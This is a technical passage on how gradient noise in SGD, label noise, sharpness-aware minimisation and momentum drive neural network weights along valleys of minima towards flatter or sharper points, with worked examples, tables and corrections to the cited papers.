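The valley floor is the line v = 0, where the loss is zero, and h(u) is the curvature of the walls at position u. The gradient is zero on the floor, but elsewhere it has a component ½h′(u)v² along the valley, so gradient descent moves u towards smaller h on either side of the floor. Gradient noise keeps v away from zero, so this push continues.

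The displacement v settles into its long-run fluctuations much faster than u moves. If the noise variance in the v direction is c, the average of v² is ηc/(2h) for small steps, and so

du/dt = −½h′(u) · ηc/(2h) = −(ηc/4) · h′(u)/h(u)

The drift depends on how c varies with the curvature. For a batch size of 1:

- If c = σ²h, then du/dt = −(ησ²/4)h′(u), which is gradient descent on (ησ²/4)·h(u).
- If the noise is isotropic, with c = σ² everywhere, u descends on (ησ²/4)·log h(u).

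A batch size of B divides both by B. The drift is slow because its rate is proportional to η and each step covers a time η, so u moves by an amount proportional to η² per step. Suppose h(u) = 1 + u², σ² = 1, η = 0.01 and B = 10, with c = σ²h/B. Starting from u = 2, v settles within a few dozen steps, but u takes about 140,000 steps to fall to 1. Doubling η makes u fall about four times faster.

In a valley with many steep directions, the noise along each one contributes to the drift. Wei and Schwab found that the drift lowers a function f of the curvatures if the noise variance along each direction i is hᵢ ∂f/∂hᵢ, where hᵢ is the curvature along that direction. The measure of sharpness that decreases therefore depends on the kind of noise.

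| Noise variance across the valley | What the drift lowers |
|---|---|
| Equal in all steep directions | Product of the nonzero curvatures |
| Proportional to h | Trace of H |
| Proportional to h^1.5 | Sum of h^1.5 |
| Proportional to h² | Frobenius norm of H |

The product and the trace of the curvatures can rank two points differently. A point with curvatures 10 and 0.1 has a smaller product (1 against 4) but a larger trace (10.1 against 4) than a point with curvatures 2 and 2. Isotropic noise therefore favours the first point, despite its steeper wall, and noise proportional to H favours the second. The table assumes that the ratio of noise to curvature is the same in every steep direction and everywhere in the valley.

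### Proofs for label noise

The best-understood case is label noise that changes at every step. The optimiser adds +σ or −σ at random to the label each time it computes a gradient. With squared loss, the gradient on example i at a point that fits the clean labels is ±σ∇fᵢ, so S = σ²H exactly. This noise persists at such points, whereas the noise from sampling batches vanishes.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that a point with zero training error attracts label-noise SGD only if it is a local minimum, within the valley, of the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖². This average equals the trace of H wherever training error is zero. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on one-dimensional data and measured the length of the curve it fitted to the points. Without label noise, the final length was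 about 5.2. With label noise, the network first reached nearly zero error, and much later the length fell to about 4.3.

Their proof covers η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move by about η^0.4, a distance that shrinks to zero as η does. Ignoring constants, η = 0.0001 gives 2.5 million steps and a movement of 0.025. A proof has to cover about 1/η² steps, or 100 million for this η, to follow the drift over a distance that does not shrink.

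Li and colleagues reached this time scale. Instead of the weights themselves, they track the point of the valley at which gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) would arrive from the current weights. The fast movement across the valley then drops out. If Y is the tracked point and one unit of time t is 1/η² steps, label noise with B = 1 gives, in the limit of small η,

dY/dt = −(σ²/4) × gradient of Tr(H) along the valley

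There is no random term, because noise proportional to H has no component along the valley. The result assumes that the valley is smooth, that the number of nonzero curvatures is constant along it, and that the weights start close enough for gradient flow to reach it. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it studies, label-noise SGD approaches the valley exponentially fast in the small-step limit.

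Li and colleagues write each coefficient of a linear regression as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and train a and b. For inputs of +1 and −1, the trace of H is proportional to the sum of aⱼ² + bⱼ². The smallest possible value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² for a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so the drift towards a smaller trace leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of |wⱼ|. Such fits tend to have many zero coefficients. If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, a number of examples proportional to κ ln d is enough to recover them from almost any starting point, while gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

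*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related transition. Training starts in a lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their initial values, and label noise drives the network out of this regime.

### Other kinds of noise

Li and colleagues' equation holds for any noise covariance. Noise along the valley makes the weights wander randomly on the floor. The weights in Ignashin and colleagues' language model kept spreading this way along nearly flat directions. Noise across the valley produces the drift, and correlations between the two kinds of noise add another drift term.

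For general noise, the drift need not lower any fixed quantity. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes the drift of SGD as a "semi-gradient", meaning the gradient of a product of H and a noise-dependent matrix, with that matrix treated as constant. The matrix actually changes as the weights move along the valley, so the function they descend can keep changing. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, give an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever. It is therefore impossible to prove that SGD always moves towards flatter points without conditions on the noise.

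### Label noise with larger steps

Damian and colleagues removed the assumption of small steps. Their result follows from the exact variance for SGD in a quadratic bowl, ηc/(h(2 − ηh)). With c = σ²h/B, the push along the two-weight valley becomes

du/dt = −(ησ²/(2B)) · h′(u)/(2 − ηh)

This is gradient descent on −(σ²/(2B))·log(1 − ηh/2), which reduces to (ησ²/(4B))·h for small ηh, as before. The drift is twice as strong as the small-step formula gives at ηh = 1, and twenty times as strong at ηh = 1.9. With many steep directions, the drift lowers the trace of H when η is small, and the largest eigenvalue as that eigenvalue approaches 2/η.

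They proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus this penalty within a number of steps polynomial in 1/η. A stationary point may not be the flattest point of the valley. The proof assumes that training starts near a point with almost zero loss.

To test the theory, they started ResNet-18 at two poor solutions for CIFAR-10, both with 100% training accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent produced the first, which had a test accuracy of 76%. They produced the second by having the network memorise random labels and then training it on the true ones, which gave a test accuracy of 48%. From each solution, they trained with B = 256 and flipped each label with probability 0.2. The trace of H fell and the test accuracy rose, matching that of ordinary SGD from a random start in the first case and coming within 1% of it in the second. Larger learning rates had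 a stronger effect.

This is good evidence that label noise can move a network out of a sharp solution, but some of the movement may not have been drift along a valley. The experiment used cross-entropy, and flipping labels changes the average loss as well as the noise. With flipped labels, the average loss is lowest when the network assigns the original label a probability of about 0.8. The starting networks had been trained without flipped labels and were probably much more confident, so part of the change was ordinary descent to a new minimum.

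### Why isotropic noise does less

Isotropic noise also produces a drift in the two-weight valley, but it moves u directly as well. With h(u) = 1 + u², σ² = 1 and B = 1, the drift at u = 2 is about −0.2 over 1/η² steps, while the random movement has a standard deviation of about 1. The long-run density of u under the SDE would be proportional to 1/√h(u). In this valley that falls only as 1/|u|, so the area under it is infinite. There is therefore no long-run distribution, and u keeps wandering further out.

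Li and colleagues print a factor of ½ in front of the drift for isotropic noise, but their general formula gives ¼, and only ¼ agrees with the density 1/√h.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, found the same problem in a regression model with squared weights, f(x) = Σ vᵢ²xᵢ. They proved that when there are at most a third as many examples as weights, the long-run distribution under isotropic Gaussian noise typically does not exist, even if all the true weights are zero. With label noise, SGD recovers a sparse set of true weights from an arbitrarily large starting point. This result requires strong label noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages.

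Label noise multiplies each weight vᵢ in their update by 1 plus a random number. If one step raises a weight by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, the weight ends at 99% of its original value. A typical weight therefore shrinks unless the data keep it large. Isotropic noise doesn't have this effect because it adds random amounts of the same typical size to large and small weights.

HaoChen and colleagues conclude that noise which varies with the weights pushes them towards places where the noise is small, in addition to any preference for flat minima. In their model, the two effects cannot be told apart with label noise, because its covariance at an exact fit is proportional to H. They also trained the VGG-19 network with large batches on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Adding Gaussian noise of the best size improved the validation result by about 2%, while label noise improved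 it by about 15%, enough to match the small-batch result.

### A penalty on batch gradients

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached a preference for small noise by a different route. They consider training that uses every example once per epoch. The average position after an epoch, over all orders of the batches, then follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

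L + (η/4) × (average of ‖g‖² over batches) = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4)Tr(C)

The derivation compares different orders of the same M batches. Here gⱼ and Hⱼ are the gradient and Hessian of batch j at the start of the epoch.

1. To second order in η, the epoch moves the weights by −η times the sum of all gⱼ, plus η² times the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.
2. Every order is as likely as its reverse. On average the sum over pairs is therefore half the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all j ≠ k.
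3. That equals half of M²H∇L minus half the sum of Hⱼgⱼ. Gradient flow on L produces the M²H∇L part by itself.
4. What remains is −(η²/2) times the sum of Hⱼgⱼ. Since Hⱼgⱼ is half the gradient of ‖gⱼ‖², this is descent on the penalty.

Smith and colleagues neglect terms of order (Mη)³, which they call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 examples, B = 100 and η = 0.01, Mη is 5. They also study only the average over runs, not the path of a single run.

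On the valley floor ∇L is zero, so the penalty reduces to (η/4)Tr(C). When the noise is isotropic, Tr(C) is the same everywhere on the floor, so the penalty produces no drift, whereas the two-weight calculation predicts descent on log h. The two results differ because they assume different sampling. Suppose batch b has the loss ½h(u)v² + ξ_b·a(u)·v, where the ξ_b sum to zero over an epoch and have variance 1, so that c = a². Before batch b comes up, the noise from the other batches moves v, on average, to the side where ξ_b·v is positive. Batch b then pushes u towards smaller a, with an average push of −(η/4)c′(u).

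This push dominates in directions with curvature much smaller than 3/(ηM), the crossover that Kühn and Rosenow found for epoch-based sampling. In directions with much larger curvature, the push −(ηc/4)h′/h dominates, and it is the only push when the label noise or the batches are independent from step to step. If c is proportional to h, with the same factor along the whole valley, the two pushes add up to −(η/4)c′(u) for any epoch length. The penalty on batch gradients and the drift towards a smaller trace are therefore the same effect under this condition, but can otherwise differ.

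### Minimising fluctuation instead of sharpness

Many papers treat Tr(C) and Tr(H) as interchangeable late in training. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025), for example, uses the Fisher argument to conclude that penalising the noise approximately penalises Tr(H). Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that this equivalence fails for networks with several outputs. In their account, SGD minimises gradient fluctuations, which can increase sharpness.

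Consider squared loss at a point where the network fits the data apart from label noise that is independent of the inputs. Let output a have noise variance sₐ², independent of the other outputs, and let Hₐ be the average of ∇fₐ∇fₐᵀ. Then

Tr(H) = Σ Tr(Hₐ)

Tr(S) = Σ sₐ² Tr(Hₐ)

If every output has the same noise variance σ², the fluctuation Tr(S) is just σ² Tr(H), and minimising one minimises the other. This always holds for a single output, which is the case that the proofs for label noise cover. Otherwise Tr(S) is a weighted sum that gives little weight to curvature in the quiet outputs. Since no weight is below the smallest noise variance s²_min or above the largest s²_max,

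s²_min Tr(H) ≤ Tr(S) ≤ s²_max Tr(H)

The same inequality holds for correlated label noise, with the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the noise covariance matrix Σ_ε as the constants. Xu and colleagues print it with Tr(H) and Tr(S) swapped, which cannot be right. If every output has noise variance 4, Tr(S) is four times Tr(H), but their version would make it a quarter of Tr(H).

The corrected inequality also bounds how much sharper the point with the least fluctuation can be than the flattest point, where the trace takes its smallest value, T_min. Tr(S) at the least-fluctuation point is no larger than at the flattest point, where it is at most s²_max·T_min. The trace at the least-fluctuation point is at most its Tr(S) divided by s²_min, and so at most s²_max/s²_min times T_min. If the largest and smallest noise variances differ by a factor of two, SGD can at most double the trace by favouring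 this point over the flattest one.

### A linear network that becomes sharper

Xu and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a deep linear network with D layers, f(x) = W_D⋯W₁x, and labels y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is label noise. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but can make the minimum much sharper, so the valley contains arbitrarily sharp points.

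The smallest case shows why SGD might choose a sharper point. Take two layers, two inputs with variance 1, and V equal to the identity, so that each output should copy one input. Hidden unit 1 receives input 1 with weight p₁ and passes it to output 1 with weight 1/p₁. Hidden unit 2 does the same for input 2 and output 2 with p₂. The loss has four steep directions, one for each pair of an output a and a hidden unit b, with curvature

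p_b² + 1/pₐ²

In each of these directions the noise variance is sₐ² times the curvature. The two-weight argument then implies that the weights drift towards points where the sum of the curvatures, each weighted by its sₐ², is smallest. This sum is Tr(S), so the drift here matches the fluctuation principle.

If both outputs are equally noisy, the weighted sum is smallest at p₁ = p₂ = 1, the flattest point, where the trace of H is 8. If the noise instead has standard deviation 1 in output 1 and 10 in output 2, the weighted sum is smallest at p₁² = 0.14 and p₂² = 1.41. Moving there from the flattest point lowers Tr(S) from 404 to 313 but raises the trace of H from 8 to 18.7. Most of the curvature is now in the two directions that belong to the quiet output, where it creates little noise.

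Xu and colleagues found the general formula for any depth and any V, input covariance and Σ_ε, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. They obtain it by minimising the loss plus the fluctuation penalty in the limit of small η. All the points with the least fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness does not depend on the initial weights. For V equal to the identity and noise with standard deviations 1 and σ in two outputs, so that Σ_ε = diag(1, σ²), the trace is

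(D − 1)·[2(1 + σ)^(D−2)(1 + σ²)]^(1/D)·(1 + 1/σ) + 2·[2((1 + σ)²/(1 + σ²))^(D−1)]^(1/D)

The flattest point has a trace of 4D. The table gives the ratio of the two.

| σ | 2 layers | 3 layers | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 18 | 21 | 26 |

Xu and colleagues summarise the ratio for deep networks and very unequal noise as max(σ, 1/σ). They are right that it grows in proportion to σ, but the exact ratio is (1 + σ)²/(4σ), which is about σ/4 when σ is large. Their value is larger because they approximate the smallest trace as D instead of 4D. If the noise differs by a factor of 10 in standard deviation, or 100 in variance, a deep network ends up about three times as sharp as it needs to be.

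### Experiments with unequal label noise

Xu and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs, using fresh data at every step, η = 0.01 and B = 10. They compared noise of standard deviation 10 in both outputs with noise of standard deviation 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other. With equal noise, the network reached the smallest possible trace, 12. With unequal noise, the trace rose during training, as the formula predicts. Runs that started from weights of different sizes ended at the same sharpness, so the trace can rise or fall during training depending on where it starts.

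Partway through a run with unequal noise, they also switched from SGD to gradient descent on a single fixed batch of 1,000 examples. The sharpening stopped, so gradient noise had been causing the trace to rise. This sharpening differs from the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues described, which also happens with the full batch.

The other experiments used nonlinear networks:

- A two-layer ReLU network with 4 hidden units learned the outputs of a random one with 100, under noise of 3 in both outputs or 3 and 0.03.
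- A ReLU network with 128 hidden units classified MNIST digits with cross-entropy. The noise was 10 in all ten label entries, or 10 in five and 1 in the other five.
- A small transformer learned from a larger random one, with noise of 4 in all eight outputs, or 4 in one and 0.04 in the rest. Recurrent networks (RNNs) learned in a similar set-up.

In all of them, unequal noise led to a larger trace than equal noise. The ratio between the two traces grew as the noise became more unequal, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to limited training time, because very unequal noise takes very long to have its full effect. The transformer's inputs were random vectors, so that experiment did not test the effect on language.

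Xu and colleagues made the noise unequal by reducing it in some outputs, so the runs with unequal noise also had less noise in total, which weakens the comparisons. In their theory, the total affects the speed of the drift but not the final sharpness. A nonlinear network with less noise could therefore be sharper only because it has drifted less far towards flat points. Keeping the total variance fixed, or repeating the switch to full-batch descent in the nonlinear networks, would show whether slower drift explains the difference. For the linear network, the switch and the agreement with the formula are already convincing evidence.

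### How often do fluctuation and sharpness differ?

Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could explain sharpening in language models, since function words such as "the" are easy to predict and nouns and verbs are not. Unequal noise alone does not imply sharpening, because with cross-entropy the curvature also changes with the difficulty of the prediction. If the labels follow the probabilities the model assigns, S equals H, as in the Fisher argument, however much the difficulty varies between words or classes. The drift then lowers the trace. Their MNIST experiment does not contradict this, because its labels were not single classes. They added Gaussian noise to the label vector and turned the result into probabilities, and the covariance of such labels need not match the curvature.

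The conflict can therefore arise in regression with several unequally noisy outputs, or in classifiers whose probabilities do not match the data. Networks that memorise their labels are an extreme case of this mismatch. If they are trained with squared loss and no label noise, SGD stops at the first exact fit it reaches. With cross-entropy, the drift slows as the network becomes more confident.

The analysis by Xu and colleagues keeps only the leading effect of the learning rate η, and they note that a large η might suppress the sharpening. The two-layer example supports this. At its sharper resting point, the largest curvature is 8.5. With η = 0.2, the push against curvature in that direction would be nearly seven times what the small-step formula gives, so the weights would settle at a flatter point.

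## How does sharpness-aware minimisation change the noise?

In the two-weight valley, the weights drift towards flatter points because gradient noise keeps them slightly off the valley floor. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) deliberately moves them a short distance uphill to compute each gradient. This changes both the average direction of a step and its noise.

### The algorithm

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. They therefore set out to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Finding that highest point exactly is too expensive, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step:

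1. Draw a batch and compute its gradient g at the weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch there.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary SGD step with this new gradient.

If g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the uphill step is (0.03, 0.04). Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. Foret and colleagues found that ρ = 0.05 is a good default. A WideResNet (a wide convolutional network) trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 had an error of 16.5% with SAM and 18.8% with SGD, even though they let SGD train for up to twice as many epochs.

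### How the Hessian enters twice

Unnormalised SAM (USAM) is easier to analyse. Its uphill step is ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖, so it is longer where the gradient is larger. If H_b is the Hessian of the batch, the gradient at the uphill point is, to first order in ρ,

g(w + ρg) ≈ (I + ρH_b) g(w)

For a quadratic loss this is exact. The extra term ρH_b g changes the drift because H_b g is half the gradient of ‖g‖². Averaged over batches, USAM therefore descends on

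L + (ρ/2) × (average of ‖g‖²) = L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2)Tr(C)

Smith and colleagues found the same penalty for SGD with shuffled epochs, but with η/4 in place of ρ/2. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, USAM's penalty is ten times as strong.

The same term also changes the noise. If H_b is close to H, the noise covariance becomes (I + ρH)C(I + ρH), so the variance along an eigenvector with curvature h is multiplied by (1 + ρh)². In the two-weight regression with ρ = 0.05, this factor is 1.5² = 2.25 in the steep direction and 1.005² ≈ 1.01 in the shallow one. The table gives the noise variances at the minimum for B = 10.

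| Optimiser | Steep direction (h = 10) | Shallow direction (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 0.01 |
| USAM, with H in place of H_b | 2.25 | 0.0101 |
| USAM, with the actual H_b | 2.62 | 0.0114 |
| SAM, with H in place of H_b | 2.0 | 0.0102 |

The actual batch Hessians give more noise because batches with large inputs have both larger gradients and larger curvatures.

The weights themselves spread less than the noise suggests. USAM also strengthens the pull towards the minimum, from h to h(1 + ρh), so the SDE's weight variance is

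V = ηc(1 + ρh)/(2h)

In the steep direction it rises by a factor of 1.5, from 0.0005 to 0.00075.

Normalised SAM behaves differently when gradients are small, because its uphill step always has length ρ. With B = 1,000, the noise variance in the steep direction is 0.01 for SGD but about 0.32 for SAM. Increasing the batch size therefore reduces the noise much less under SAM than under SGD.

### SDEs for SAM and its variants

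*An SDE for Modeling SAM* (Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) derives SDEs for USAM, SAM and DNSAM, an intermediate version that divides the uphill step by the norm of the full gradient. This makes DNSAM easier to analyse, but running it takes a lot of computation. If the noise doesn't depend on the weights, the equations have the following parts.

| Algorithm | Uphill step | Loss that the drift descends on | Noise covariance |
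|---|---|---|---|
| USAM | ρg | L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² | (I + ρH)C(I + ρH) |
| DNSAM | ρg/‖∇L‖ | L + ρ‖∇L‖ | The same, with ρ/‖∇L‖ in place of ρ |
| SAM | ρg/‖g‖ | L + ρ × (average of ‖g‖) | C plus a term proportional to ρ that contains H |

The equations assume that ρ shrinks at least as fast as √η. The derivation drops drift terms of order ρ², which are then of order η, so the SDEs are weak approximations of order 1, like the usual SDE for SGD. If ρ shrinks as fast as η, the terms proportional to ρ are also negligible, and the SDE of SGD is accurate to order 1 for all three algorithms.

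Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tested this on a quadratic loss and on three small learning problems, including one in which a 20-layer network imitates another. With ρ = η, the SDE for SGD described every algorithm well. With ρ = √η, that SDE's error was much larger, while the new SDEs still tracked their algorithms. Leaving out the correct noise terms made the equations for USAM and DNSAM less accurate, so the extra noise has a measurable effect on the path of training.

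They argue that this noise makes SAM more likely to leave sharp minima. To support this, they ran the optimisers on quadratic bowls of increasing curvature, and the loss of SAM and DNSAM rose further above that of SGD as the bowl became sharper. The experiment shows that the weights fluctuate more in a sharp bowl, but it doesn't measure escape because a quadratic bowl has no exit.

### Attraction to saddle points

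SAM's uphill step can also pull the weights towards saddle points. Consider a direction with curvature −0.1, where the loss is highest at x = 0. Gradient descent from x = 0.03 moves away from zero. SAM with ρ = 0.05 first steps uphill, past the top, to x = −0.02. The slope there has the opposite sign, so applying this gradient at x = 0.03 moves the weight towards zero. If SAM starts at x = 0.08, the uphill step only reaches x = 0.03, and SAM moves away from the saddle, though more slowly than gradient descent.

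Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues proved that, on a quadratic saddle, the noise-free equation for full-batch SAM pulls the weights toward the saddle whenever ‖∇L‖ is at most ρ times the size of the weakest negative curvature. Such a region of attraction exists for every positive ρ. The saddle attracts USAM only if ρ|λ| > 1 for every negative curvature λ, so at ρ = 0.05 every negative curvature would have to be below −20.

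Finite steps can weaken the attraction by making the weights bounce across the saddle, which does not happen in the continuous-time equation. Suppose the saddle also has a direction with curvature 10, and η = 0.01. SAM then bounces along that direction between points about 0.0026 on either side of the saddle, where x − 0.1(x + 0.05) = −x. The gradient there is 0.026, and the saddle attracts only when the gradient is below 0.005, so the weights leave at about 80% of the speed of gradient descent.

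In experiments on a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, full-batch SAM got stuck when it started too close to the saddle at the origin. It trained immediately from a scale of 0.005 or more, but did not move at 0.001 or less. DNSAM escaped from extremely close starting points because its noise grows without limit as ‖∇L‖ approaches zero. In 100,000 simulated runs near a quadratic saddle, DNSAM repeatedly moved towards the saddle and away again. All the runs would eventually leave, but much more slowly than with SGD.

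### Which measure of sharpness does SAM lower?

Neither the gradient penalty nor the larger noise is needed for SAM to find flatter points of a valley. In the two-weight valley L = ½h(u)v², take v close to zero. The uphill step places the weights a distance ρ up the wall, where the slope along the valley is ½h′(u)ρ². The position u therefore drifts at the rate

du/dt = −½ρ²h′(u)

SGD has the same drift, except that the average of v² replaces ρ². For h(u) = 1 + u², η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, SAM moves u from 2 to 1 in about 28,000 steps, even with the full batch. SGD with label noise takes about 140,000 steps with σ² = 1 and B = 10.

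When there are many steep directions, the drift depends on which of them the uphill step follows. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) analysed this in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* for a smooth valley of minima and small η and ρ. Their analysis covers about 1/(ηρ²) training steps, or 40,000 at these settings.

- Full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of H. Near the valley floor it bounces from side to side, and the bouncing gradually turns towards the steepest direction, so the uphill step climbs the steepest wall.
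- SAM with one example per batch lowers the trace of H. At an exact fit with one output, each example's loss curves in only one direction, so the gradient near the fit points along it. Each step lowers the curvature of one example, and the average of these curvatures is the trace.

This result does not extend to other batch sizes. If two batches have Hessians with different steepest directions, no single displacement of the weights from the minimum aligns each batch's gradient with that batch's steepest direction. Wen and colleagues leave the question open for these batch sizes, although they are the ones that matter in practice.

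The full-batch proof also requires ρ to be much smaller than η, whereas in common settings, such as η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the two are similar in size. Luo and colleagues, whose work comes next, say this condition forces ρ to be exponentially smaller than η. That overstates it, because ρ = η² satisfies the condition for small η.

### Adding the steepest direction explicitly

The drift that lowers sharpness is proportional to ρ², which is exactly the order that the SDEs of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues drop. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, kept it. Their SDE descends on

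L + ρ × (average of ‖g‖) + (ρ²/2) × (average of uᵀH_b u), where u = g/‖g‖

with u held fixed when differentiating the last term. The noise also gains terms of order ρ². The approximation is still of order 1, but ρ may now shrink as slowly as η^(1/3). In a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, this SDE followed SAM's loss, accuracy, gradient norm and largest eigenvalue much more closely than the earlier one.

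The last term penalises the largest eigenvalue only if u points along the steepest direction. Luo and colleagues found that u was poorly aligned with this direction throughout training in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their optimiser, Eigen-SAM, therefore estimates the steepest direction every 100 steps and adds to u the component of that direction perpendicular to the gradient, multiplied by α. This requires about 5 to 10% of the computation of an SGD step on top of SAM's two gradients. The table shows the test accuracies in percent.

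| Network | Data | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |

Eigen-SAM gains 0.3 to 0.9 points over SAM. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, both the largest eigenvalue and the trace were also smaller than with SAM at the end of training. The correction is modest, however. At α = 0.2, the best value tested, when the gradient is perpendicular to the steepest direction, only about 4% of the perturbation's squared length lies along that direction. *X-SAM* (2026) also uses the dominant eigenvector to correct the gradient.

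SAM's lead over SGD depends on the training budget. All three optimisers had 200 epochs here, so SGD computed half as many gradients. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* compares SGD trained for 400 epochs with SAM trained for 200, and ResNet-18 reached 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with both. SAM was still ahead by 0.8 percentage points with ResNet-50 and by 1.7 with a WideResNet.

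### Does the benefit come from the noise or the drift?

The two-weight valley allows a direct comparison. Take USAM with label noise, c = h/10, η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, at a point where h = 2. The push along the valley has three parts, all proportional to h′:

- The spread of v contributes 0.00033h′, compared with 0.00025h′ for SGD. The increase is the whole effect of the amplified noise, partly offset by the stronger pull.
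- The uphill step moves the weights further up the wall, which contributes another 0.00025h′.
- The penalty (ρ/2)Tr(C) contributes 0.0025h′.

The total push is about 12 times that of SGD, and four-fifths of it comes from the penalty. The penalty requires gradient noise, which enters through the drift because each batch steps uphill along its own noise. The amplified random motion adds less than 3% of the total.

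Experiments with m-SAM are also good evidence that noise amplification isn't the source of SAM's benefit. This variant splits each batch into micro-batches of m examples, gives each its own uphill step, and averages the resulting gradients. As m decreases, test accuracy improves, as Foret and colleagues first observed, but the noise amplification stays about the same or shrinks. "Unveiling m-Sharpness" shows that the penalty in the unnormalised version is (ρ/2m)Tr(S), so splitting a batch of 128 into micro-batches of 16 makes the penalty eight times as strong, while the noise in the averaged step stays about the same. In normalised SAM, the extra noise falls because the separate uphill steps partly cancel. In the two-weight regression with B = 10, the variance in the steep direction is about 2.0 for m = 10 and 1.2 for m = 1.

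The paper also reports restarting training from one of the poor minima that Damian and colleagues had produced, with η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.005. Smaller micro-batches reduced the gradient variance faster and restored test accuracy sooner. In a separate comparison at the end of training, the trace of the gradient covariance was 572 for SGD and 198 for SAM. As with SGD, a smaller gradient variance implies a smaller trace of H only if the noise is proportional to the curvature.

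Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, split the batch gradient into a part along the full gradient and a remainder, which is noise. Taking SAM's uphill step along the full gradient alone gave lower accuracy than plain SGD on several datasets, while taking it along the noise alone did better than SAM. Most of the gain over SGD disappeared when the uphill step used noise from a different batch.

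The different-batch test removes the variance penalty, because the noise in two independent batches is uncorrelated, but it also weakens the extra noise. In the steep direction of the two-weight example, using different batches would lower the noise variance under USAM from 2.25 to 1.25. The result fits the drift explanation but doesn't rule out a contribution from the noise. A cleaner test would add noise of the amplified size and shape to SGD without changing the drift, but none of these experiments does this.

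Luo and colleagues tried to isolate parts of SAM by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two altered algorithms. Adding the penalty ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss gave 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for SAM. Making SAM step downhill instead of uphill before computing the gradient gave 94.4%. This reversal keeps the terms of order ρ² but changes the sign of the terms of order ρ, so the optimiser is biased towards large gradients and has less noise in steep directions. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the terms of order ρ matter, but not whether they act through the drift or the noise.

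The penalty doesn't separate the two effects either if each step computes it on its own batch. The gradient of the penalised loss is then g + ρH_b g/‖g‖, which matches SAM's gradient to first order in ρ, including the extra noise. The half-point gap would then come from the higher-order terms.

Those omitted terms can be important in ReLU networks. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of gradient penalty. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, both reached 76.8% accuracy. Increasing the penalty up to ρ = 0.1 improved the GELU network but harmed the ReLU network. They trace the difference to the curvature of the activation function. A ReLU bends only at a single point, so the Hessian at the current weights leaves out the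 bend, and so does a penalty that relies on this Hessian. SAM computes a real gradient at a distance ρ, so its uphill step can cross such bends. The factor I + ρH is therefore likely to be a less reliable guide to SAM's noise in ReLU networks than in smooth ones.

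## What do momentum and adaptive step sizes do to the noise?

Unlike SAM, momentum and Adam use the ordinary batch gradient, but they average it over recent steps. Adam also divides the average by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Developers train most large models with Adam or its variants, so the theory of SGD applies to those models only if the link between noise and curvature still holds with these changes.

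### Momentum spreads each batch's noise over many steps

Momentum SGD moves the weights along a running average m of the batch gradients:

m(k) = β m(k−1) + (1 − β) g(k)

w(k+1) = w(k) − η m(k)

A new gradient makes up a share 1 − β of momentum's running average, and that share is multiplied by β at every later step. Over all steps, these shares add up to 1, so the noise of one batch moves the weights as far in total as in SGD, but the movement is spread over about 1/(1 − β) steps. With β = 0.9, that is about ten steps.

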